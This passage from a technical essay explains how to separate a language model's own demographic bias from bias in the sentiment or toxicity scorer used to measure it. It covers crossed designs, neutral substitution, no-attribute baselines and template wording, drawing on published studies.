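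They take the average absolute difference in sentiment between a text from one set and a text from the other, square it, and divide by the product of the same averages within each set. A value of 1 means that texts differ no more between the sets than within them. For sentiment, five of the six models scored between 1.00 and 1.03, and InstructGPT, the largest model, scored 1.09. So the sentiment of the John and Jane texts differed very little once all of them named Jane. Unlike a difference in means, the measure ignores direction, so it doesn't show which name got the more positive texts. They scored sentiment with VADER, whose word list probably treats "John" and "Jane" alike. The swap would matter more with a trained classifier.

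Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues show why with a sentence GPT-2 wrote that called a white man bigoted and homophobic. When they changed "white" to "black" throughout, Detoxify rated it 14% more likely to be toxic and 43% more likely to be an insult. They use this difference, which is the scorer part for a single text, as a reason to compare only texts that name the same person. They don't measure how much such changes affect the scores on average. To complete the crossed design, they would have had to score the original John texts and the Jane texts rewritten as John texts.

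Other researchers have tested the scorer on the language model's input instead of its output. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, had language models summarise the care records of 617 older people in London, each in a male and a female version. Before scoring the summaries, Rickman ran three sentiment and regard classifiers on the records themselves. One, based on DistilBERT, gave significantly different scores to the male and female versions of the same record, so Rickman dropped it. Screening scorers this way is useful, but a classifier may react differently to a short summary than to a long record. A difference that isn't statistically significant may also be large enough to matter when the gap under study is small.

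In *Nationality Bias in Text Generation*, Venkit, Gautam and colleagues (2023) made a weaker check by running 193 bare prompts, such as "The French people are", through VADER. Every prompt scored 0.00. They then used VADER to score GPT-2's stories of up to 500 words. The check is nearly enough for VADER because it scores text from a word list, and a word that isn't on the list adds nothing in any sentence. Bare prompts would reveal little about a trained classifier, because the effect of a word on its score depends on the rest of the text.

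Another version of the model part comes from replacing both groups' terms with a neutral word, as *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) did for gendered words.

### Why Wasserstein distances don't add up

The Wasserstein-1 distance that Huang and colleagues use doesn't split into two parts like this. If every text in the example where the two biases cancel gets exactly the mean score of its set, the distance between the two groups' original texts is zero. The distance between the swapped texts about A and the original texts about B is 0.06, and so is the distance between the texts about A before and after the swap. Distances can't be negative, so these two add up to 0.12 instead of canceling.

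Still, the scorer can move the measured distance only so far. Write P(i, j) for the distribution of scores whose mean is m(i, j). At any threshold τ, let a, b and c be the shares of texts above τ in P(A, A), P(A, B) and P(B, B). For any three numbers, |a − c| is at most |a − b| + |b − c|. Since the Wasserstein-1 distance is the average of such differences over all thresholds, the same holds for the distances:

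W₁(P(A, A), P(B, B)) ≤ W₁(P(A, A), P(A, B)) + W₁(P(A, B), P(B, B)).

This is the triangle inequality: a direct route is never longer than a detour. Applying it to the same three distributions in a different order gives a lower limit too, and together they give

| W₁(P(A, A), P(B, B)) − W₁(P(A, B), P(B, B)) | ≤ W₁(P(A, A), P(A, B)).

The measured distance differs from the distance due to the language model by at most the distance due to the scorer. If the measured distance is 0.13 and the swap moves the scores of the texts about A by a distance of 0.03, the distance due to the model is between 0.10 and 0.16. If the measured distance were 0.02 with the same scorer, the distance due to the model could be anywhere from 0 to 0.05.

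The distance due to the scorer can be no larger than the average absolute change in score when the term changes. Moving each text's score to the score of its swapped copy turns one distribution of scores into the other, and the Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest average move that can do this. The changes must be absolute because signed changes can cancel out, as changes of about 0.04 in each direction did in some of the anger systems of 2018. A scorer like that adds almost nothing to the raw gap but could still move a Wasserstein distance by up to 0.04.

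The individual fairness score averages the distances over all pairs of groups, so the limit also applies to it if the researcher averages the scorer's distances in the same way. With 29 occupations, each of Huang and colleagues' 290,000 texts would need 28 copies with the occupation swapped, about 8.1 million in all. If the researcher leaves out the opening, only the continuations that mention the occupation need new scores, which would mean about two million for the model trained on Wikipedia.

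### Error bars

The model part is harder to measure precisely than the scorer part. Suppose the scores of single texts have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the researcher samples 1,000 texts per group from one template. The model part compares two different batches of texts, so its standard error is about 0.013. The scorer part compares each text with its own swapped copy, so the differences between texts cancel out. If the effect of the swap has a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is about 0.003. *Position* (2026), a paper on evaluating fairness in generative models, recommends giving paired prompts the same random seed, so that both groups' texts are sampled with the same random numbers. This may reduce the noise in the model part somewhat, but the texts soon diverge once one word differs.

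More texts won't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of templates. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022) compared how often Detoxify called texts about women and texts about men toxic, using two sets of prompts. Lengthening the texts from 40 to 50 tokens left the ratio unchanged for one set and lowered it by 6% for the other. A researcher who wants to draw conclusions about a language model in general, and not just about ten particular openings, needs error bars that include this variation. Resampling whole templates, a form of the statistical method called the bootstrap, provides them:

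1. Draw ten templates at random from the ten in the test, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each template drawn, take all of its texts, both originals and swapped copies.
3. Calculate the four means and the two parts from these texts.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the results is the error bar.

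Suppose the model part averages −0.045 over ten templates and varies between them with a standard deviation of 0.06. The error bar then runs from about −0.08 to −0.01. Treating the 10,000 texts per group as independent would make it less than a quarter as wide, from about −0.053 to −0.037. With so few templates, even the wider range is probably a little too narrow. It also can't correct for biased selection, such as choosing templates because they produced large gaps.

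*Same Sentence, Different Construct* uses this method with 325 hateful templates and 2,000 repetitions in its test of language models that classify hate speech. In 10.5% of the templates, the verdict of one model, Hy4 Preview, depended on which of seven groups the statement named. The error bar ran from 7.4% to 13.8%, and would be nearly six times as wide with ten templates.

### Sentences that break the split

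The split assumes that swapping the identity term leaves the rest of the meaning intact. *Social Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2022), which swaps gendered words to test automatic measures of text quality, explicitly assumes that the swap doesn't affect human judgements. The sentence "The Muslim person could hardly wait for Ramadan to begin" breaks the assumption. It expresses joy, but with "Christian" in place of "Muslim", a reader may wonder whether it is ironic. If the scorer rates the swapped version lower, the split counts the difference as scorer bias, although a careful human reader might also rate it lower. The model part under the Christian terms will also be too low.

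Sometimes the swap breaks the grammar. Healey and colleagues had to rewrite one sentence by hand because it began "My neighbor, who has bipolar disorder and his brother", and exchanging the two descriptions would have produced nonsense. Having a language model do the rewriting solves that problem but can introduce other errors. In *FairPair*, GPT-3.5 changed "you forget something, it's hard" to "you don't forget something, it's hard" while changing John to Jane. The text passed all of the paper's automatic checks because nearly every other word was the same. An added "don't" can easily change a sentiment score more than the name does.

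A researcher can remove the texts for which a swap makes no sense. Rickman left out records that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy, because they would describe a different situation if the person's gender changed. The researcher has to remove each such text from both the original and the swapped set and recalculate the raw gap, or the two parts won't add up to it. The result applies only to the remaining texts. If the language model treats the groups differently mainly on topics specific to one of them, removing those texts also removes much of the bias that the test was meant to find.

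The split also assumes that the scorer reacts to the identity term and not to other words associated with the group. "The Muslim person could walk to the mosque in five minutes" and "The Christian person could walk to the church in five minutes" are equally neutral. Suppose the scorer takes 0.05 off any text that contains "mosque". Changing "Muslim" to "Christian" leaves "mosque" in the sentence, so the 0.05 penalty counts towards the model part. If 40% of the texts about Muslims mention a mosque, the model part will be 0.02 too low, and the researcher will attribute the scorer's bias to the language model.

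Such words are common. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, they included "Helsinki" for Finland and "fashion" for designers. According to *Position*, generative models routinely infer a person's group from indirect signs such as names and hobbies, and a scorer built on a language model may do the same. The effect can be large, as it was for the two Bengali words for water.

The scorer part therefore covers only the reaction to the words that the researcher swaps, and the rest of the scorer bias stays in the model part. Swapping more words, such as "church" for "mosque", would move more of that bias into the scorer part, but it could also remove real differences in what the language model writes. If the model writes that every Muslim character goes to a mosque while the Christian characters go to work, that is a stereotype, and changing "mosque" to "church" would hide part of it. Choosing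 which words to swap requires a judgement about what counts as naming the group, so researchers should publish the list of swapped words with the four means.

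## Replacing or removing the identity term before scoring

Neutral substitution replaces the identity term in each text with a word such as "person", so it needs only one new copy of each text, while the crossed design needs one for every other group. For Huang and colleagues' 29 occupations, that means one copy instead of 28. If the scores still differ between groups once no text names its group, the difference comes from the rest of what the language model wrote, or from the scorer's reaction to clues to the group in that text.

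### Making the neutral copy

Suppose a test of religious bias produces the text "The Muslim woman could see that other Muslims were waiting, so she sat down." The researcher then does the following:

1. Find every mention of the group, in both the opening and the continuation. Here these are "Muslim" and "Muslims".
2. Replace each mention. An adjective can often simply go, but a noun needs a substitute, so "other Muslims" becomes "other people".
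3. Repair the grammar, for instance by changing "an atheist man" to "a man".
4. Score both the neutral copy and the original.

The copy reads "The woman could see that other people were waiting, so she sat down." The words "woman" and "she" stay because the test is about religion. In a gender test they would also have to be replaced, and "so they sat down" would leave it unclear who sat down.

A simple search-and-replace makes mistakes when replacing identity terms. With "left-handed" as the neutral word, it can change "The Black man ordered a black coffee" to "The left-handed man ordered a left-handed coffee." It also misses synonyms that aren't on its list.

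In the notation of the crossed design, m(A, N) is the mean score of the texts generated for group A after the neutral word N has replaced the identity term. The raw gap again has two parts:

m(A, A) − m(B, B) = [m(A, N) − m(B, N)] + {[m(A, A) − m(A, N)] − [m(B, B) − m(B, N)]}.

The first bracket is the model part. The rest is the scorer part, the difference between the effects of the two identity terms. With invented neutral scores added to the earlier example, the split looks like this:

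| | Original | Neutral copy | Effect of the identity term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts generated for A | 0.52 | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Texts generated for B | 0.62 | 0.615 | +0.005 |
| Difference | −0.10 | −0.045 | −0.055 |

These two parts match the averages from the crossed design. The last column also shows that nearly all of the scorer part comes from the reaction to A's name, which the crossed design can't show. This conclusion depends on the choice of neutral word. A word that raised every score by 0.05 would make A's name look harmful and B's look harmless, even if the reverse were closer to the truth.

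### Replacement words that researchers have used

*The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* replaced the group with "XYZ" in 360 generated texts that were to be rated by people rather than a program. Three annotators rated each text, and the replacement was meant to keep their own attitudes to the group from affecting their ratings. Pronouns still reveal the person's gender in two of the paper's example texts: "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" and "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone." They do not reveal race or sexual orientation, which the study also covered.

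For a study of chatbots, Smith, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *I'm sorry to hear that*, used "left-handed". They built HolisticBias, a dataset of nearly 600 descriptions of people, and put these into lines such as "Hi! I am a Catholic grandmother." They collected at least 240,000 replies each from versions of two chatbots, DialoGPT and BlenderBot 2.0. A classifier then sorted the replies into 217 styles, such as sympathetic or confused. Before classifying a reply, the team replaced any mention of the description with "left-handed", which they considered neutral-sounding. ("Left-handed" is itself one of the descriptions in the dataset.)

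In the larger version of BlenderBot, the sympathetic styles varied most between descriptions. The classifier may still have reacted to the topic, because replies to people who were hard of hearing often asked about hearing aids. One reply also contained "I am a guy who is hearing impaired", which a search for "hard of hearing" would miss. But evidence that doesn't depend on any scorer suggests a real difference. The chatbot wrote "I'm sorry to hear" in 30.3% of its replies to 20 descriptions of disability, and in 4.5% of its replies to 20 descriptions of gender, religion or sexual orientation. Smith and colleagues chose both sets because they produced strongly characteristic replies, so the contrast between two typical descriptions would be smaller.

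A third approach makes the identity term less specific in stages. Lee and Kim (2024), in *Improving Commonsense Bias Classification by Mitigating the Influence of Demographic Terms*, first changed "Afghanistan" to "Asian" and then "Asian" to "people". Their classifier labels short statements about groups as positive, neutral or negative. It had labelled "Iraq causes war" neutral and "Sweden causes war" negative, although human annotators labelled both negative. In a template test, a scorer like this would miss hostile text about Iraq.

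After the second replacement, the classifier agreed with the human labels on 87.4% of the sentences, up from 84.5%. This is some evidence that removing mention of the group makes scores more accurate, but it is weakened by the fact that when Lee and Kim analysed origin, gender, profession and religion separately, no category improved by more than 0.6 percentage points. Accuracy for religion stayed at 66.7% throughout. The other reported measures for religion are exactly what a classifier would get by giving every sentence the same label, which would explain why replacing words made no difference.

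They also measured the effect of each term by hiding it and counting how many labels changed. Their index is the absolute difference between the number of positive and negative changes, divided by the number of sentences that contain the term. Changes in opposite directions cancel out here too, as they did in some of the 2018 anger systems, so reporting both counts is better.

### Is the replacement word neutral?

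The replacement word can carry some sentiment of its own. If "left-handed" lowers every score by 0.02, it lowers m(A, N) and m(B, N) equally, and the model part stays the same. But the word distorts the model part if it affects the scores of one group's texts more than the other's.

Even a meaningless word can change a classifier's score, and the size of the change can depend on the template. HolisticBias includes eight words, among them "fitch" and "blicket", as a baseline for unfamiliar descriptions. Smith and colleagues ran the sentences through a classifier that estimates the probability that a message is offensive. In the frame "I'm [a … person]", sentences with "fitch" scored 3% to 4%, about one percentage point above the 2.5% average for all descriptions. In the frame "I love [… people]", they scored 74% to 76%, about 30 points above the average of 45.2%.

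Suppose a researcher replaces the identity term with "fitch", and the language model writes "I love" sentences in 20% of its texts about A and 10% of its texts about B. The word "fitch" would then make the texts about A look about three percentage points more offensive, even if the classifier would otherwise treat both sets alike. A check that used only plain sentences such as "I'm a fitch person" would not reveal the problem.

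A better check is to make several neutral copies of each generated text, for example with "person", with "local person" and with the identity term deleted, and calculate the model part for each version. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, at least one of the replacements affects the groups' texts unequally. The researcher should then report the whole range, because choosing one replacement after seeing the results makes it easy to choose the one that gives the preferred result.

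### Letting a language model remove the names

Hundreds of thousands of texts are too many to edit by hand, and a word list misses too many terms, so the obvious tool is another language model. In *What is in a name?*, Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025) used Gemini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to delete the names of people, places and organisations. In early trials, language models were more accurate at this than ordinary name-recognition software.

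They studied embedding models rather than sentiment. These models turn a text into a list of numbers so that a program can measure how similar two texts are. They wrote ten sets of three paragraphs, each consisting of an original, a paraphrase with different names, and a paragraph that kept the names but changed the meaning. A good embedding model should rate the paraphrase as more similar to the original than the paragraph with the changed meaning. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the 14 models scored between 0.07 and 0.71. Most of them usually rated the paragraph with the same names as more similar. After the deletions, all 14 scored at least 0.94.

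The improvement is striking given that deleting names left some sentences ungrammatical. For example, "Ganga and Yamuna are two mighty rivers" became "and are two mighty rivers." Replacing names with codes such as "CHAR_A" avoids these gaps, but Manchanda and Shivaswamy found that the choice of code affected the results. Using codes instead of deletion lowered one model's score from 0.955 to 0.875 and raised another's from 0.98 to 1. The researchers recommend deletion, though ten sets of paragraphs are too few to establish that it works better.

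A sentiment scorer may be less accurate on sentences broken by removing words. If it scores these sentences closer to the middle of the scale, the gap between two groups will shrink. Removal could also create a gap if the language model uses more proper names in its texts about one group, because those texts will contain more broken sentences.

Deletion can also remove useful information. In a second experiment, the two researchers used the embedding models to judge 1,600 machine-written summaries and compared the results with human ratings. Deleting the names improved the rank correlation for 13 of the 14 models but lowered it from 0.359 to 0.322 for the other. Names sometimes matter to the meaning, and a summary that gets the person wrong should be rated lower.

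For neutral substitution, a tool's error rate per mention can understate how many texts still name the group. If the tool misses 5% of mentions, independently of each other, about 14% of texts that name the group three times will still contain at least one mention. The researcher should read a random sample of the edited texts for each group and count those that still name the group and those in which the tool changed something else. The counts should be separate for each group because a tool that recognises "Emily" more reliably than "Oluwafemi" leaves more of the scorer's bias in the texts for Oluwafemi's group.

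Even a tool that follows its instructions perfectly leaves clues to identity if those instructions are too narrow. Manchanda and Shivaswamy told the language models to keep "he" and "she", which suited their purpose but would make a test of gender bias ineffective. In a test of religion, changing "The Muslim person could hear Ahmed calling from the mosque" to "The person could hear Ahmed calling from the mosque" hides very little, because "Ahmed" and "mosque" remain. As in the crossed design, the scorer's reaction to such clues is still counted in the model part. Neutral substitution at least avoids the contradiction that swapping in "Christian" would create here, where a Christian person would be called from a mosque.

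### Scoring only the continuation

The simplest control is to score only the model's continuation, unedited and without the opening. This removes one mention of the identity term per text, but not the mentions in the continuation, which were common in Huang and colleagues' models. A chatbot may even repeat the whole opening. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, 17.3% of the larger BlenderBot's replies repeated the user's line word for word, so scoring only the reply would not remove the term in those cases.

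Discarding every continuation that names the group would stop that leak but bias the sample, because a language model may write its most hostile sentences when it mentions the group again.

There is also an argument for keeping the opening. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* scored the opening and the continuation together, on the grounds that partial sentences are unlike the text that scorers are built for. Removing the opening can also reverse the apparent sentiment. For example, "have been kinder to us" sounds like a complaint on its own, but it is high praise after the opening "The Muslim person couldn't."

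Such errors cancel out only if they are equally common for both groups. Suppose the language model writes this praise in 30% of its texts about A and 10% of its texts about B, and all its other texts score 0.5. The scorer gives the praise 0.9 as a full sentence and 0.3 as a fragment:

| | Mean for A | Mean for B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentences | 0.62 | 0.54 | +0.08 |
| Continuations only | 0.44 | 0.48 | −0.04 |

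Cutting off the opening has reversed the result, and the group that received more praise now appears to be worse off.

Replacing the identity term with a neutral one in the full text gives "The person couldn't have been kinder to us", a complete sentence that names no group. Scoring only the continuation is still a reasonable quick check, particularly when the template's opening carries no negation or emotion. If it gives a very different gap from scoring the full text, the researcher should find out whether the identity term or the broken sentence caused the difference.

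### Subtracting the score of a bare sentence

Another cheap control measures the scorer's reaction once per group and subtracts it from every text. For texts about Muslims, the corrected score would be

f(text) − [f("This is a Muslim person") − f("This is a person")].

If the bare sentence scores 0.1 lower with "Muslim" in it, the researcher adds 0.1 to the score of each text for that group. The researcher only has to score one additional sentence per group and doesn't have to edit any texts.

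Adding the identity term's effect back to every score overcorrects if the researcher scores only continuations and many of them never mention the group. Suppose the identity term for Muslims lowers a text's score by 0.1 but appears in only a quarter of the continuations, so the scorer lowers the group's mean by 0.025. Adding 0.1 to every score then raises the mean by 0.075 too much, which would make the language model appear to favour Muslims. Correcting only the texts that contain the term avoids this.

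A deeper problem is the assumption that an identity term has the same effect in every sentence. The offensiveness scores from HolisticBias show how badly that can fail. The last column gives the standard deviation between descriptions, which indicates how much the choice of description affects the score:

| Sentence frame | Mean score | Standard deviation between descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm [a … person]." | 2.5% | 8.6 points |
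| "I have a friend who is [a … person]." | 5.0% | 14.3 points |
| "What do you think about [… people]?" | 11.1% | 17.2 points |
| "I love [… people]." | 45.2% | 30.8 points |
| "I hate [… people]." | 99.5% | 1.1 points |

The description affects the score most in the "I love" frame. It has little effect in the "I hate" frame because almost every sentence there already scores near the top of the scale.

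Subtracting a baseline measured in the first frame can therefore make hatred of gay people look milder than hatred of long-haired people. Sentences of the form "I'm [a … person]" scored 20% to 30% with "gay" and almost zero with "long-haired". In the "I hate" frame, every description scored at least 85%. After subtraction, hatred of gay people would score at most 80% and hatred of long-haired people at least 85%.

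These figures come from a classifier of offensive language, and a sentiment scorer might react more evenly. But sentiment scales have limits too, and Kiritchenko and Mohammad's audit also found effects that depended on the sentence. Subtraction is defensible with a word-list scorer whose list omits the identity terms, but the correction is then zero. With a trained classifier, scoring a neutral copy of each text takes more work but measures the effect in the sentence where it occurs.

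### When the group is part of the meaning

All these controls treat a scorer's reaction to the identity term as an error, but sometimes the reaction is correct. "The person could always find a way to make money" reads as a compliment. With "Jewish" before "person", it repeats an old antisemitic stereotype, and a good scorer of harmful content should rate it worse. A researcher using neutral substitution would attribute the difference to scorer bias and record the language model's sentence as positive.

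How often this happens depends on what the scorer is supposed to measure. If it measures only emotional tone, the two versions arguably deserve the same score, and the test isn't meant to detect the stereotype. Over-correction is more serious when researchers make the same edit before scoring text for toxicity, stereotypes or regard, because those scorers are meant to assess what a text implies about a group.

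In other cases the substitution is harmless, but the scorer still fails to detect the stereotype. In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, GPT-2 continued "The Black man worked as" with "a pimp for 15 years", and wrote that the white man had been a police officer, a judge and president of the United States. The content differs sharply even with both groups hidden. But when the researchers gave "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" to two popular sentiment tools, both rated it neutral. Restoring the group's name wouldn't necessarily help, because if the rating then fell, the cause might be the word "Black" and not the stereotype.

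Someone has to read the texts to tell whether the scorer's reaction is justified or prejudiced, because the scores alone don't show this. The most useful texts to read are those whose scores differ most between the original and the neutral copy. If they are mostly harmless sentences like "The Muslim woman sat down", the difference comes from the scorer's bias. If many express stereotypes, like the sentence about money, the researcher should also report the original scores and count how often the language model repeats such stereotypes about each group.

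## Counterfactual templates and the prompt that names no group

Neutral substitution edits text the language model has already written. A researcher can also leave the group out of the prompt. For the template "The ___ person could", the language model then continues "The person could". The continuations of this no-attribute prompt give a baseline for what the model writes when the prompt names no group.

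But a baseline does not remove the scorer's bias. If the scorer takes 0.1 off any text that contains "Muslim", the texts about Muslims will score 0.1 below the no-attribute texts even when the language model writes equally positively about everyone. Only deleting "Muslim" from the texts before scoring would close that gap.

Subtracting the baseline from both groups doesn't help either. If m(0) is the mean score of the no-attribute texts, then

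[m(A, A) − m(0)] − [m(B, B) − m(0)] = m(A, A) − m(B, B),

which is the raw gap again, with all of its scorer bias.

The baseline is useful for something else. A raw gap of 0.10 doesn't show whether the model writes worse about A than about an unspecified person, or better about B. To find out, the researcher can compare the baseline with the neutral copies of each group's texts. The two match well, because deleting "Muslim" from "The Muslim person could" produces exactly the no-attribute opening. If the baseline in the earlier invented example is 0.60, the result is:

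| | Original score minus baseline | Part from the language model | Part from the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Group B | +0.02 | +0.015 | +0.005 |

Without the neutral copies, the language model would appear to penalise A by 0.08, almost three times the true figure.

### Low scores for "White" and "Black"

In 2021 DeepMind used a no-attribute prompt to test its language model Gopher. The team followed Huang and colleagues' method, but with about three times as many templates and a tenth as many texts for each. It wrote or borrowed 34 templates for race and religion, 31 for occupations and 30 for countries, and sampled 100 continuations of 50 tokens from every filled template. The race test used six identity terms (Asian, Black, White, Latinx, Indian and Middle Eastern) plus the no-attribute version, and the mean for each was based on 3,400 texts. Google's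 service scored only the continuations, not the filled templates.

The texts for "White" and "Black" had notably low mean scores, while the no-attribute texts had a slightly positive mean. A researcher who tested only "White" and "Black" might have found them about equal and missed that both scored lower than the no-attribute texts.

To explain the low scores, the team counted the words in each set of texts and subtracted one set's counts from another's. These are some of the nouns with the largest differences:

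| Sets compared | More common in the first | More common in the second |
|---|---|---|
| White, no attribute | man, person, racist, racism, race, color, skin | life, someone, time, car, disability, home |
| Black, no attribute | man, hair, person, police, skin, racism, race | someone, life, car, time, disability, lot |
| Black, White | hair, police, care, community, music, beauty | racist, race, privilege, racism, man |

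The team attributed the pattern to markedness. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) explains markedness as the tendency to leave dominant groups unmarked, as the assumed default, and to name other groups explicitly. A newspaper may call someone "a Black novelist" but will usually call a white novelist just "a novelist". When a writer does call someone white, the text is often about race. A language model trained on such writing will tend to continue "The White person could" with something about racism. Text about racism is likely to get a low sentiment score whether it defends racism or condemns it.

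If this is right, the low score for "White" is weak evidence of how Gopher writes about white people when nobody has mentioned their race. The explanation works less well for "Black". Black people are a marked group in English, and the words in Gopher's texts about them were more varied, yet those texts scored low too. The scorer may also have contributed to the low scores. The adjectives that most distinguished the two sets from the no-attribute texts were "black" and "white" themselves, so many of the continuations scored by Google's service still contained the identity terms. Scoring neutral copies would have shown how much those terms affected the scores.

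The no-attribute prompt isn't perfectly neutral either. In Gopher's texts, "disability" was among the nouns that appeared more often with this prompt than with either "White" or "Black", perhaps because people so often write "a person with a disability". Leaving the slot empty also made some templates ungrammatical. "This [group] owned business" became "This owned business", and "Just because you're [group] doesn't mean" lost a word it needed. Dropping such templates from the whole comparison is safer than comparing broken sentences with intact ones.

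Models also differ in how they treat a prompt that names no group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) gave three language models requests for advice and asked them to guess whether the user was Black or white, with "Unknown" as a third option. When a request contained no clue to race, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 answered "White" nearly every time, while GPT-5.2 usually answered "Unknown". The models were guessing about a user rather than a character in a story, but the results suggest that for some models the baseline is close to a sample of text about white people, and for others it isn't. A researcher who wants to use the baseline as a stand-in for the unmarked group should check whether this is true of the model under test.

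### Classifiers that label "White" sentences negative

Markedness can affect the scorer as well as the language model under test. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) turned language models into sentiment classifiers and tested whether the classifiers' errors depended on the race named in a sentence. The models came from the RoBERTa, OPT, Llama and Mistral families, none newer than 2024. The team fine-tuned five versions of each model on 11,855 sentences labelled negative, neutral or positive.

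They then ran the classifiers on three sets of templates filled with terms for six groups: African American, American Indian, Asian, Hispanic, Pacific Islander and White. The Amazon set contains sentences such as "I'm sick of the [group] stereotypes", with equal numbers of each label. NS-Prompts contains job descriptions from Wikipedia, all neutral, with a group added before the job, as in "A White cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons". The third set uses the first halves of sentences from *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, such as "[group] was a pimp".

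Because every sentence has a correct label, the researchers could count errors instead of comparing scores. For each group, they took the share of positive and neutral sentences that a classifier wrongly labelled negative and subtracted the average share across the six groups. If a classifier made this error on 20% of the sentences for one group and 12% on average, the group's false-positive gap was 0.08. They calculated a second gap in the same way for sentences wrongly labelled positive. The results for the White group were:

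| Template set | Sentences | Wrongly labelled negative | Wrongly labelled positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 3,300 | Significantly more often than average in most models | Significantly less often in all models |
| NS-Prompts | 48,840 | More often in RoBERTa and Llama 2, about average in the rest | Significantly less often in all models |
| *Babysitter* sentences | 5,555 | More often in many models | Less often in many models |

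African American sentences often showed the same pattern. How unevenly the errors were spread across groups varied by model. Averaged over the three sets, the groups with the highest and lowest rates of wrongly negative labels were 0.207 apart in Llama 2 13B, but only 0.020 apart in Llama 3 8B, the newest model in this part of the study. White was one of these two extreme groups in 58% of cases, and in all cases for wrongly positive labels. With six groups, any given group would be at an extreme a third of the time by chance.

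That comparison is a little unfair to the White group, which had a third as many sentences as the American Indian group and half as many as the African American group, apparently because the templates used one term for it and two or three for the others. Averaging over several terms makes a group's result less extreme. But this can't explain why the errors for White sentences were so consistently in the same direction.

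The fine-tuning data don't seem to be the cause. When the team skipped the fine-tuning and asked six models for the sentiment of each Amazon sentence, the error rates were noisier, but White and African American sentences again usually got too many negative labels and too few positive ones.

Kohankhaki and colleagues conclude that these gaps probably don't reflect a real bias against white people. They hypothesize that phrases such as "White cartoonist" are so unusual in the training text that the models make more mistakes on them. They tested this only indirectly, by looking for the same pattern in other unmarked groups. Sentences that called someone heterosexual showed a similar pattern, and so did sentences about men, though less often at a statistically significant level. A direct test would require training a language model from scratch on text that names every group equally consistently,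 which the team left for future work because of the cost.

Rarity alone seems an incomplete explanation. "Pacific Islander cartoonist" must be an even rarer phrase than "White cartoonist", yet the researchers describe no raised error rate for Pacific Islanders. The word lists from Gopher suggest another mechanism that also results from markedness. A model may learn to treat "white" as a sign of a negative text, as the simple classifier described earlier did with "immigrant". The earlier version of the paper, *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* (2024), also cites Bai and colleagues' study of generated text, in which "Black" and "White" had the lowest sentiment both before and after the model's safety training.

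An audit of a scorer can go wrong because of its templates. Suppose a scorer lowers a sentence's score by 0.05 if the sentence contains "Black" or "White". An auditor who compares only Black–White pairs would find no difference and pass the scorer. But a language model may state the race of its Black characters and not of its white characters, and then the scorer will lower the scores only of the texts about Black characters. The auditor would have caught this by also testing the same sentences with no group named. An auditor can also make the opposite mistake and reject a scorer for its reaction to "White", even though that word would rarely appear in the text it has to score.

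Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest comparing marked and unmarked versions of a sentence, such as "a White CEO" and "a CEO", but warn that the unmarked version represents a mixture of people, not just the default group. For a template test, the crossed design is simpler. It measures the scorer's bias on the generated texts, which name each group exactly as often as the language model does.

### The same sentence in other words

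Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, tested how much an audit depends on its exact wording. They took seven templates with emotion words from Kiritchenko and Mohammad's corpus and wrote 40 new versions by hand. For example, "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]" became "[person] is feeling [emotion] due to the situation". They changed tenses and punctuation, substituted synonyms, and switched between active and passive. A small group of experts checked that the meaning stayed about the same. They then ran all the sentences through one RoBERTa-based classifier and tested, for each template, whether the classifier scored sentences about men or women significantly higher.

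Thirteen of the 40 new versions gave a different verdict from their original. A significant advantage for men disappeared in nine, appeared in three, and became an advantage for women in one. The count of 13 somewhat overstates the instability, because a small change can move a result across the threshold for significance. The effect of rewording also varied a lot by template. None of the 12 rewordings of two templates changed the verdict, while four of the seven rewordings of another did.

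That experiment concerns a scorer, but wording also affects the language model under test. The Gopher team used the template "The [occupation] was a" and compared how likely the model was to continue it with female words, such as "woman" or "girl", and with male words. The measured gender bias fell slightly as the models got larger, but not when "was" was replaced with "is". Seshadri and colleagues found a much larger effect in a model that fills in blanks. It associated 22% of positive traits more with men than with women when the template was "[person] is [trait]", 67% with "was" and 6% with "can be described as". Both tests read the probabilities directly from the model, so no scorer could have caused the differences. Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki (2024) found in *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations* that changing the prompt could even alter which models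 ranked as the most biased.

More recent models may be less sensitive to wording, at least on some tasks. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, judge applications that differed only in the applicant's name. At first, rewording the instructions seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points on a scale from 1 to 5. But the reworded subset happened to pair the Black and white names with different applications. When they compared the same applications, the effect of the wording shrank to about 0.01. Wording has less room to affect a single number than a free continuation, so the result may not carry over to template tests. Researchers running template tests could still easily make the same mistake of comparing groups on different material. To avoid it, every group has to appear in every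 template, and a researcher who drops a template for one group has to drop it for all of them.

The situation a template describes can matter more than its wording. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) asked 11 language models to rate the urgency of calls in 15 pairs of scenarios. The calls in each pair differed in a person's race, gender or religious appearance. Six pairs, all describing violence in progress, such as a stabbing, showed almost no bias in any model. The other nine described less obvious threats and produced all of the measured bias. Sentiment templates probably behave similarly. An opening that leaves little doubt about the tone of what follows, such as "I am always impressed with the [occupation] because", gives the identity term less room to change that tone than "The [group] person could" does.

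### More templates or more texts

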